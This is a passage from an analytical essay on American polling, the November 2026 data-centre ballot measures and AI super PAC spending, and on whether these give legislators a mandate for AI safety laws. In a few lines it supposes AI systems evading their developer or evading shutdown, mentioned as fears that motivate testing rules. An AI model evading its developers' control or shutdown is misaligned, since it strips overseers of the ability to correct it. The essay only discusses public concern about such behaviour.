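The proposals on the ballot were more specific than the idea in the polls. Opponents could point to particular clauses and argue, for instance, that a person who lent a rifle to a friend might break the law. Voters also learned the National Rifle Association's position. People who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no because that leaves things as they are.

If support for AI rules fell as far, by about 35 points, the 78% for mandatory standards would become about 43%, less than a majority. That is probably too pessimistic, because millions of gun owners expected the background checks to affect them personally, whereas a testing rule would directly affect only a handful of companies. The 14-point drop in the joint SB 1047 poll is a more plausible guide to the effect of arguments and endorsements alone, though respondents spent a few minutes on it and a campaign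 lasts for months. AI companies could also reach more people than the gun lobby ever did by telling their users that a rule would delay the next model.

Some majorities on AI issues do hold up in a vote, as with data centres. Annenberg found last summer that 61% of adults opposed new ones nearby, including 44% who were strongly opposed, and opponents won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests in November. Residents knew where the buildings would go and had heard from both sides, but few voters know that much about model testing.

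### Which measures hold up

Support is firmest for requiring somebody outside the company to test the most powerful models before release. This support crosses party lines and reached 89% in Verasight's survey. It is strongest when the tester is independent. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48% wanted the government to, and 37% wanted companies to test their own systems. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 questions on federal oversight, support was lowest, at 59%, for tests by government experts. A bill that requires testing by outside auditors therefore has more support than one that puts a federal agency in charge of the testing.

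In a Verasight poll, 80% supported letting the government block a release, but the question included no objection. Companies would fight this part of a testing law hardest, so support could be a good deal lower after a campaign. Support for liability is harder to judge because the questions on SB 1047 combined it with testing. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey had no question on liability or incident reporting.

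Support for a pause or ban depends mostly on the alternative. It was 68% when respondents considered the Sanders-Casar bill, 63% when the alternative was no regulation, 48% when it was continued development with its benefits, and 21% when it was mandatory standards. Someone who thinks public support for a measure is enough for a mandate can cite the polls in favor of mandatory testing, allowing for some loss of support in a campaign. To cite them in favor of a pause, she would first have to show that Congress won't pass testing rules instead.

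## Whether supporters fear catastrophe or something else

In the autumn of 2026 several pollsters asked Americans about catastrophe directly, and most respondents said it was among their worries. Yet those who think a mandate covers only what voters had in mind tend to assume that most people back AI safety rules because of jobs, children, power bills or dislike of technology companies.

### What people say when pollsters ask about catastrophe

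A Quinnipiac University poll found in September that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Respondents also had everyday complaints. Of those polled, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

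Even without a breakdown of one answer by another, the totals show that at least two thirds of those who backed independent safety standards also told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. Standards had the support of 86% of respondents, and at most 27% were unconcerned about human survival or gave no answer. Even if all of that 27% backed standards, the other 59 points of support must have come from people who were concerned. People who were very concerned made up a smaller share of supporters, between 28% and 44%, depending on how many of them backed standards.

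Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents (systems that act without a person directing each step), and 12% gave no opinion. Those who chose human misuse may have been thinking of fraud, fake videos or terrorism. Fear of terrorism falls within the purpose of SB 53, which counts expert help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk. A ban on superintelligence mainly addresses the fear of the 33% who chose autonomous agents.

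The question also had people choose between two dangers, even if neither worried them. Since 85% chose one, at least 12% of respondents must have done so without having said they were concerned about human survival.

The advocacy group Demand Progress surveyed 2,000 adults for *AI Safety Toplines* (2025). Of these, 63% believed AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, for instance to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users, while 17% didn't and 20% were unsure. Since the question combined weapons with blackmail, some of the 63% may have been agreeing only about blackmail. More people, 76%, thought companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, so at least 13% wanted proof of safety without being convinced of the danger.

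When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that respondents to a September poll also favored slowing development but not stopping it, and that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

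### Jobs come first, but most people have more than one worry

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 found that 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% thought it could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. The fear of losing control is less common than the fear about jobs, but it is still a majority view, and it isn't new. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation, in a poll taken about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The two questions were worded differently, so the closeness of the figures is partly luck, but the 2023 result makes it unlikely that the incidents of summer 2026 created the majority.

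In August 2025 Ipsos had also asked people about the purposes of regulation, which gets closer to their reasons for supporting it. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 68% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety and 61% to ensure economic stability, with majorities in both parties for each. "Public safety" could mean anything from self-driving lorries to bioweapons, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want rules only because they worry about their jobs.

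*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 members of NORC's randomly recruited panel, interviewed between 24 and 28 September. About eight in ten rated protecting workers highly important, and roughly the same share said this of human control, so at least six in ten must have given both answers. Earlier sections gave the parent who feared for her son and the neighbour who feared a weapon one reason each for backing a testing rule, but these figures suggest that most people have more than one.

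People in this poll did distinguish between aims, although they could easily have rated many as very important. Only about half gave promoting innovation that rating.

A bigger problem is that respondents may not have understood "human control" as safety researchers do, to mean that people can still stop or correct an AI system. A respondent might have meant that a person rather than a program should decide whether she gets a loan. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and that far more people expected AI to weaken than to improve our ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships. Some of the eight in ten were probably thinking of control in this everyday sense. The Reuters/Ipsos question is more reliable on this point because it mentioned a risk to humanity's future.

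The Associated Press also interviewed some respondents for an article that the Los Angeles Times printed. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to kill everybody, and said he didn't know where AI would end up. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, talked about protecting children and privacy. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in Albuquerque, thought AI could make people lazy and cost them personal connections, but its speed didn't bother her. Three people chosen by reporters aren't a representative sample, but Theusch shows that someone can have both fears and still put his job first.

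### Support among people who aren't gloomy about AI

Some people want more regulation of AI even though they expect it to be good for the country. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, asked what effect AI would have on the United States over ten years. Among people who expected a very positive effect, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 53% thought the current level of regulation was about right. Among those who expected a very negative effect, 83% said the government had done too little. The very positive group was only 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, so the 43% could be off by more than ten points in either direction.

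Ambivalent respondents make up about as much of the majority for more regulation as the most pessimistic respondents do. Of the 32% who expected AI's effects to be equally positive and negative, 57% wanted more regulation. The most pessimistic group was smaller, at 22% of respondents, but 83% of it wanted more regulation. Multiplying each group's size by its support shows that each contributes about 18 points of the 65% who said the government had done too little.

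Familiarity with AI doesn't remove the support either. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month said the government had done too little, compared with 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users. Among heavy users, 29% expected AI's overall effect to be good and 29% expected it to be harmful. A Johns Hopkins survey in June 2026 found that people who use AI daily want it regulated. This matters for whether the majority will last, because AI use is growing quickly. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% eleven months earlier.

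These supporters do have fears. Among Annenberg's heavy users, 69% expected AI to damage personal privacy and data security, the same share as among light users. People who are optimistic about AI can also fear a catastrophe. An engineer who expects AI to cure several cancers might tell Annenberg that its effect will be very positive, yet want tests because she puts the chance of a disaster at 2%.

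Across the two Annenberg surveys, respondents judged AI's likely effect in thirteen areas. The table shows the areas raised most often in arguments about why people support AI rules.

| Area | Expect harm | Expect benefit | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy and data security | 69% | 6% | Summer |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% | Summer |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% | Summer |
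| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 12% | Summer |
| Household utility costs | 38% | 14% | Spring |
| Medical research | 16% | 57% | Spring |

People worry most about privacy, ahead of jobs and children, although politicians talk about it less. Electricity bills are a weaker worry nationally than the local fights over data centres suggest, and about a quarter of respondents weren't sure how AI would affect them. People seem to worry about jobs as much for others as for themselves, since only 29% of adults in the spring survey were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI.

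The survey's thirteen areas did not include weapons, loss of control or human survival, so a person whose main fear was an engineered pandemic could not have said so. Much of the evidence that people support AI rules for everyday reasons comes from surveys like this one, which can't detect other kinds of reasons.

Noetel (2026) reports on a 2025 survey of Australians about risks from AI. Nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing of frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would increase their trust in AI. This suggests another reason for supporting safety rules, which is that people would like to use AI and want to be able to rely on it, as they rely on aircraft. But the result does not show a demand for legislation, because a respondent could trust AI more if it were audited and still doubt that audits are worth passing a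 law to get.

### Agreeing with a fear and volunteering it

All the figures on catastrophe so far measure prompted concern, where a pollster described the danger and people said whether it worried them. Volunteered concern is what people raise without a prompt. The best-known measure of it is a question about the most important problem facing the country, which Gallup has asked Americans for about ninety years. Pollsters offer no list and people answer in their own words, according to Newsbomb's *Gallup*, a Greek report. When Gallup asked a version of the question in 107 countries in 2025, about a third of Americans named politics and government, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026).

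Poll results depend heavily on which answers the interviewers offer. When Quinnipiac asked about people and autonomous agents, 2% of respondents said that AI would do no harm to humanity, though the interviewers hadn't offered that option. Far more would probably have chosen it if they had. Listing human extinction as an option likewise raises the share of respondents who choose it.

Respondents to a ranking question see AI on a list but have to weigh it against other issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In that survey, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Of all voters surveyed, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

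That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top. So only about a third of the 6% who ranked it that high thought AI likely to end humanity, not much more than the share of all voters who thought so. Rounding makes the third imprecise, but most voters who rank AI highly seem to do so for some reason other than extinction.

"Don't care", in The Argument's headline, may be unfair to the 25%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, offered a better explanation when it studied the same pattern in April 2023, soon after technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause. It surveyed 2,444 American adults online, asked separately about support, belief and daily worry, and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that:

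- 51% would support a pause on some AI research, and 25% would oppose one;
- 70% wanted AI regulated in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 21% didn't;
- 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives;
- 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty;
- 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic.

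Rethink Priorities found that daily worry about AI was linked to a general expectation that AI would do more harm than good, and less strongly to a belief that it might cause extinction. It suggested that job losses may be easier to imagine, and that people may think more about dangers they could do something about. A worker can retrain when her job is at risk, for example, but can do little in the short term about an AI system evading its developer. If these explanations are right, the fears people volunteer are a poor guide to which dangers they think are worst.

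The 2023 figures also show how much answers can vary with the wording of the question. YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to cause extinction, about twice the share that Rethink Priorities estimated for the next fifty years. YouGov gave no time limit, so its respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future.

Taken together, the polls show that the number of people who fear catastrophe falls as the question demands more of them.

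| What respondents said | Share | Poll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They are concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future | 62% | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 |
| They are very concerned about the threat to human survival | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% | The Argument, May–June 2026 |
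| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |

Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a thousand could honestly be among the 73%, because "could potentially" includes even very small chances. The AI Policy Institute's high figures on losing control of AI came from prompts of the same kind. The 27% agreed to a much stronger claim, and their share is probably the best single estimate of how many voters expect disaster. If only people like them supported safety standards, support would be a third of its actual size.

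A table breaking down support for each rule by where people rank AI among the threats they face would settle the matter. None of these pollsters seems to have published one, though The Argument sells its full tables to subscribers. Rethink Priorities came closest in 2023. It found that people who thought extinction more likely, or who worried more, were more inclined to support a pause. The link with support for regulation modeled on the Food and Drug Administration pointed the same way but was too weak to rely on. Fear of extinction may therefore explain some of the support for a pause but little of the support for ordinary regulation. That is awkward for campaigners, because the supporters who most clearly share the purpose of a catastrophe law would then be backing the measure with the least dependable majority.

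### What each kind of concern can license

The concern people express when pollsters ask about catastrophe is enough to refute the claim that laws against it serve a purpose the public doesn't share. The woman in Ohio who voted for a moratorium because of her electricity bill would probably say she was concerned about human survival if a pollster asked. Her vote still isn't support for a ban on superintelligence, but a congressman would be wrong to assume she'd find the subject absurd.

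It also makes it easier for representatives to be honest. A trustee who fears a loss of control owes her voters that reason, and about six in ten Americans already think such a loss is possible. She doesn't have to tell the union that testing will save jobs. Campaigners who talk only about children and power bills, because they expect voters to laugh at anything larger, have less of an excuse.

Prompted concern can probably also support inexpensive precautions. Few people would name lift cables among their worries, but most would say yes if asked whether a snapped cable concerned them, and they expect the city to inspect lifts. People have governments partly so that they don't have to think about such things. Incident reporting and independent testing for AI are similar. The comparison makes the case for AI rules look a little stronger than it is, because everyone knows what a falling lift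 does and nobody disputes that it can happen, whereas experts disagree about whether loss of control of AI is likely.

Claims about priority need more evidence than this. A legislator who says that the public wants Congress to deal with catastrophe before jobs, or to accept a large cost to prevent it, is describing how people weigh one thing against another, which a question about a single danger doesn't measure. The evidence on priorities mostly goes against her, because a larger majority fears the threat to workers and few voters put AI near the top of any list of issues. The need for more evidence is clearest for a pause, since its cost could be very large. If people raised the fear of catastrophe without being asked about it, that would be far better evidence that the public would accept that cost.

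Prompted concern also can't show that people asked for a law. A good number of them would have to raise the danger themselves, in answers to open questions, in letters to Congress or in their reasons for choosing a candidate. A crisis could quickly lead more people to do so. Lakshya Jain, who directs polling at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending Roe v. Wade was unpopular, but they didn't reveal how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. If opinion on AI follows the same course, voters will start volunteering their fear of catastrophe after something terrible has happened, when laws meant to prevent it would already have been needed.

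## How much it matters that AI ranks low: the November 2026 elections

Voters can hold an official to account on an issue only if enough of them will change their vote over it. Enough did in Piqua, Ohio. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that residents voted two to one in November 2026 to ban data centres from the city, and in the same election removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta a year earlier. Most of these voters would probably tell a pollster that they want pre-deployment testing of AI, but it is hard to imagine them voting out a congressman for opposing it.

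Whether AI's low rank among voters' concerns weakens a mandate depends on the kind of mandate an official claims. If she says voters elected her to carry out a promise, the promise must have won her some votes, and a low rank makes that less likely. Officials must follow a binding ballot measure even if the people voting on it care more about other issues. If she claims only that the public permits a policy, she needs only a lack of public objection, which is common on issues that decide few people's votes.

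Voters can rank AI low and still care about it. Each person has one vote to cover every issue, and someone who can't pay her rent will sensibly base it on the cost of living. An issue also can't decide anyone's vote if the candidates agree about it. If both parties promised to test AI models, almost nobody would choose between them based on AI, but the winner would still have made a clear promise.

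### Whether governments follow opinion on issues that rank low

In 2012 the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared state laws with public opinion on 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, health care and education. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time. Salience was one of the strongest influences on how often the two matched, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was.

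*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites Jason Barabas (2016) for the starker claim that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions, rather than a popular mandate, mainly determine the policy.

Later research mostly points the same way. Rebecca Bromley-Trujillo and John Poe found in 2020 that American states adopted more climate policies where climate change was more salient. Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw's 2018 study of eight decades of state policy found that policy moves towards the public's general political outlook, slowly and largely because officials already in office adapt. They measured how liberal or conservative people were, not how much people cared about particular issues, so they don't contradict Barabas. But their finding suggests that opinion can influence policy without deciding an election.

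This research describes what governments do, and it doesn't follow that they are entitled to ignore a majority whose members vote on other issues. But if lobbyists and legislators write the rules on issues that rank low with voters, an AI law that Congress passed now would mostly be their work. Its sponsors couldn't truthfully say that the public had demanded it, even if 86% of the public liked it.

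Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to give AI higher priority. They expect technology companies' lobbying and the Trump administration's sympathies to push policy towards faster development unless the public objects. In October 2025 they tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They recruited 1,063 Americans through online panels and asked each of them 15 questions. Each question showed four of 18 messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and those about existential risk came last.

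The method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. The test also took place almost a year before the Anthropic employees' warnings of September 2026, which may have changed how people respond to messages about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worry about jobs and children will create demand for structural measures against AI's risks. If that happened, AI would rank higher, and the objection that people don't vote on it would no longer apply. But the new AI voters would be voting about jobs and children. If a mandate covers only what voters had in mind, their votes would not give one for policy against catastrophic risk. The strategy may also fail to win those voters, because people in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

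Leicht wants nearly the opposite, with frontier rules settled before voters take much notice. Both plans rest on the same belief about who makes policy when voters aren't paying attention.

### Why one poll found 56% and another 1%

Exit polls offered evidence that AI had mattered in the midterms, though Cygnal offered evidence that it hadn't. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC News' exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gives a figure of over half, but this may not be independent confirmation, because American broadcasters usually share one exit poll.

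As with Pew's 44%, the form of the question probably explains most of the gap between NBC's 56% and Cygnal's 1%. Nazzaro and Frazin write that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked above data centres. Suppose a woman in Houston votes for a Democrat because petrol is expensive, and is also unhappy about a data centre planned near her home. She could call both major factors and be counted in NBC's 56%, but she would not be counted in Cygnal's 1%.

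Two polls from before the election fall between these extremes.

| Poll | What respondents were judging | Result for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| Pew Research Center | The importance of each of sixteen issues | 44% very important |
| The Argument | Which two issues mattered most to them | 6% |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% |

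All four rows can be right at once. A candidate who says that voters had AI on their minds can cite the first row. To say that AI won her the election, she needs the kind of evidence in the last row, and that evidence is against her.

The 56% is also less informative about AI policy than it looks. The question combined AI with data centres, though Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, and people who call the subject a crucial or major factor could be on either side of it. NBC found that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 32% opposed one and also called the subject crucial or major. These figures don't show how many voters were thinking about safety testing.

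Even on data centres, many people voted against their own view. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

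Some evidence does link the issue to the Democrats' victory. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, draws on their August poll of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic traits. But people who already preferred the Democrat may have come to oppose data centres because of the candidate's campaign, and a single survey can't show which came first.

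People who quote the 1% from Buchanan's poll tend to omit another of its findings. Mills reports that when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The question was worded as if some industry deserved a crackdown, but the answer is still consistent with an electorate that would welcome action on AI and was voting on other issues.

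### Forty of forty-one

The voters' choice is much clearer on the local measures, though the totals differ. The figure of 40 out of 41 is from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, and covers ten states on 3 November.

The other common figure, 44 of 45, comes from a count the Ohio Capital Journal made before all the results were in. According to WOWO, which relayed the count, 44 of 47 measures had gone against data centres and one for them, with two undecided. The count probably covers the whole year. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, reports that Ballotpedia counted 47 measures in 2026 up to 13 November, with 46 limiting data centres and one favouring them. The two counts agree if both undecided measures went against data centres.

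A third count, also of 45, covers November alone and comes from a tracker by the research firm Redbud Consulting, which Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* used on election night. Its extra measures seem to be mostly in Maine. Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026), which relies on the same tracker, names eight Maine towns with measures on the ballot, while Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, names four in a list that follows Ballotpedia's count. All the counts include the same single defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters there turned down a rule that would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, which was not a vote for a data centre.

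A win for the side against data centres could take several forms. Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, breaks the 40 down:

- in 27 cases voters approved a restriction or a statement of opposition, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine;
- in the other 13 they voted down something that would have helped a developer, such as four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio.

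Of the 50 measures that Montminy lists for the whole year, ten were advisory questions. In Joliet, Illinois, for example, voters said they didn't want data centres, but officials can legally ignore the result. The binding measures are the closest thing in American politics to a direct instruction from voters. In Edgewater, Florida, 77% voted for a city charter amendment that forbids officials to approve new data centres.

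Citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures that Ballotpedia had counted by September. That strengthens each town's instruction, because the people who gathered signatures for a proposal certainly had it in mind. But it means that most of the votes took place where opponents had already organised, and a town that is happy to have a data centre has little reason to hold a vote. So 40 out of 41 is weak evidence of how a national vote would go. Organisers in Ohio failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed to put a statewide limit on the 2026 ballot, and they now aim for 2027.

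The results held up against well-funded opposition. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high estimate, so the true ratio may be much smaller. Margins of 50 points or more, as in Edgewater, contrast with the close votes on gun background checks in Maine and Nevada.

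### The reasons voters gave

The survey behind the TPM article asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, so the concerns it recorded were volunteered. About 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% utility costs. Although the question was about buildings, one respondent wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to a demand for pre-deployment testing.

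Electricity bills seem to matter more in places that held votes. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that people in several towns were already making hard choices about money and feared what they would have to cut next. Others mentioned noise, pollution, water and officials who had shared too little information about the projects. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter told Mother Jones that people in northern Florida raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, so its residents have more reason to connect data centres with their bills than most people in a national sample.

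Whatever their reasons, people voted on rules about power, land and water. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) finds that the most common approach, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for certain large developments, including those that cover more than 50 acres or use 500,000 gallons of water a day. A company could comply with all of these rules by building its data center elsewhere and training the same model there.

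The vote was still partly about AI. CBS found that most voters think AI does more harm than good and that these voters oppose data centres near them, while people who think AI will help society are more open to them. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants described data centres as soulless places where nobody works, and some wondered whether companies would use them to expand surveillance. Persily thought wider anxieties about AI had influenced how people saw data centres.

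Not every opponent shared those anxieties. Angela Huffman, who runs the campaign group Farm Action and helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she isn't against AI or development in general. She objects that the industry gets tax breaks and gives local people too little say. Nearly 77% of voters there approved a ban. Some of them agree with her and others want AI stopped, but nobody can say how many there are of each.

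### What the money and the candidates show

Two funding groups fought over AI in the congressional races. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future, which wants lighter ones, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites an independent tracker's much lower combined total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker presumably leaves out some spending that the groups count.

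Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, with two races still uncalled at the time, while 10 of Public First's 17 won. Leading the Future's higher success rate came largely from how it picked candidates. Suppose a funder backs 40 people in safe seats, each with a 97% chance of winning, and eight in toss-up races. It can expect about 43 winners (38.8 plus 4) even if its advertisements don't change a single vote. The numbers in this example are invented, but Stan reports that Leading the Future's general election spending went mostly to safe seats.

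In competitive races, party seems to have mattered more than AI money. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest contests, in which most Republicans backed by either group lost. Leading the Future's largest bet of this kind was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have helped Andrews, but many Republicans without such a nickname also lost.

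The most expensive fight came earlier, in the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Democrats who cared only about that issue had little reason to prefer either man. The result can't show that voters rejected safety rules, though the industry's side could present it as a warning to anyone who writes AI laws. It is also poor evidence that spending decides elections, since the side that spent nearly twice as much lost.

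Winning candidates don't reliably share their funders' views, either, so their wins can't all be counted as votes for light regulation. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

A more serious problem with reading policy from candidates' victories is that voters can elect a candidate while rejecting one of his positions. Byrne (2026), in *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results*, reports that Nevada elected Aaron Ford governor with 51.5% of the vote on the same day that 62.4% approved a voter identification requirement he opposed. If everyone voted on both, at least 13.9% of voters chose Ford and approved the requirement. Without the separate ballot question,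 Ford could have claimed a mandate against voter identification even though most voters supported it.

### What the election authorises

The clearest mandate is for limits on data centres, in the places that voted for them. Gina Hinojosa perhaps has the strongest claim to a mandate beyond a single town. She promised a moratorium on data centre construction in Texas, campaigned hard on it and won the governorship. Her opponent, Greg Abbott, had himself announced a halt to new permits, which she called a pause "in name only", so it's hard to say the issue won her the election. But her voters could hardly be surprised if she kept her promise. That mandate doesn't extend to a national ban, as Mamo and the Cato writers argued from different sides.

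A mandate for oversight of AI companies is plausible. Most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, opponents of data centres often shared that view, and several winners had records on AI, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law. Trahan, Haven and Ramos each build on results like these. But the results don't show which kind of oversight voters want. Someone who distrusts AI companies might want audits, liability or protection for workers, and no ballot in November offered a choice between them.

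Reading the vote as support for a law against catastrophic risk requires a longer inference. It assumes that people who voted against data centres distrusted AI, that they wanted the government to control it, and that the control they wanted included preventing engineered pandemics or a loss of control of AI. Each step is true of only some voters. A few candidates did raise the subject. Jon Ossoff, who kept his Senate seat in Georgia, mentioned the risk of human extinction on election night, after voting had ended. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Nothing in the campaign came closer to the purpose of SB 53, but probably few of her constituents had heard of the bill.

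The polls described earlier, in which about six in ten Americans feared that AI could get out of control, support the last step of that inference better than the election alone does. They would have supported it whichever party had won. A legislator who wants to act against catastrophic risk can therefore cite those polls as permission, and gains little by also citing the election result.

The election may still change what Congress does, because members have drawn their own conclusions from it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects them to fear opposing voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money. Abbott and Ken Paxton, the Republican who lost the Senate race in Texas, had both switched sides on data centres before the vote, much as Caughey and Warshaw would predict of officials who sense that opinion has moved. If Grossback and colleagues are right about how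 quickly such beliefs wear off, Congress has perhaps a year when members will vote as though AI had ranked higher than it did. A bill would also need 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out.

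## Whether a rule backed for several reasons can be designed for one

Suppose Congress considers a bill that would make AI companies test their most powerful models before release, and the country divides into three equal blocs. The jobs bloc wants the tests because they could warn workers which occupations a new model can take over, but it thinks the idea of AI escaping human control is far-fetched. The control bloc wants the tests because they could catch a model that evades shutdown, but it thinks no test will save anyone's job. The third bloc opposes the tests and expects neither benefit.

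| Bloc | Tests are worth having to protect jobs | Tests are worth having to prevent a loss of control | Backs the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs bloc | Yes | No | Yes |
| Control bloc | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opponents | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Two thirds of the public can back a rule even when two thirds reject each reason for it. Each voter's views can be consistent, but the public as a whole then wants the rule even though no single purpose for it has majority support.

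In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers List and Pettit call this kind of result the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on each issue and base the verdict on those results, he loses, because there is a majority for each finding. List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected, no method that gives everyone equal weight, treats every question alike and always produces an answer can guarantee a consistent result.

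Christian List gives an example closer to the AI bill in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. Legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, a third of them for scientific reasons, a third for religious reasons and a third for economic ones. They would pass the protection unanimously and then vote down every proposed statement of the reason for it.

List also works out when to expect such a split. If each voter has a chance of between 29% and 50% of accepting each of two reasons, and all these judgements are independent, the split is almost certain in a large electorate. At 40%, about 64% of voters accept at least one of the reasons, but 60% reject each one. If the chance is above 50% for either reason, the split almost never happens. This may be the case for Americans, since polls described earlier found that most fear for jobs and most fear a loss of control. But those polls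 measured fears, and someone can fear for her job without seeing any connection between it and a testing rule, so the share who would accept each reason for the rule could still be below half.

### What follows for the rule's authority

If legitimacy depends on the conclusion, the bill passes without anyone having to settle what it is for. List calls this the minimal liberal account and builds it on Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements. It holds that a group should decide only what to do, because agreeing on reasons is often impossible, and trying can offend people who were content with the decision. A preamble saying that AI could end humanity might lose the jobs bloc's votes without helping the bill.

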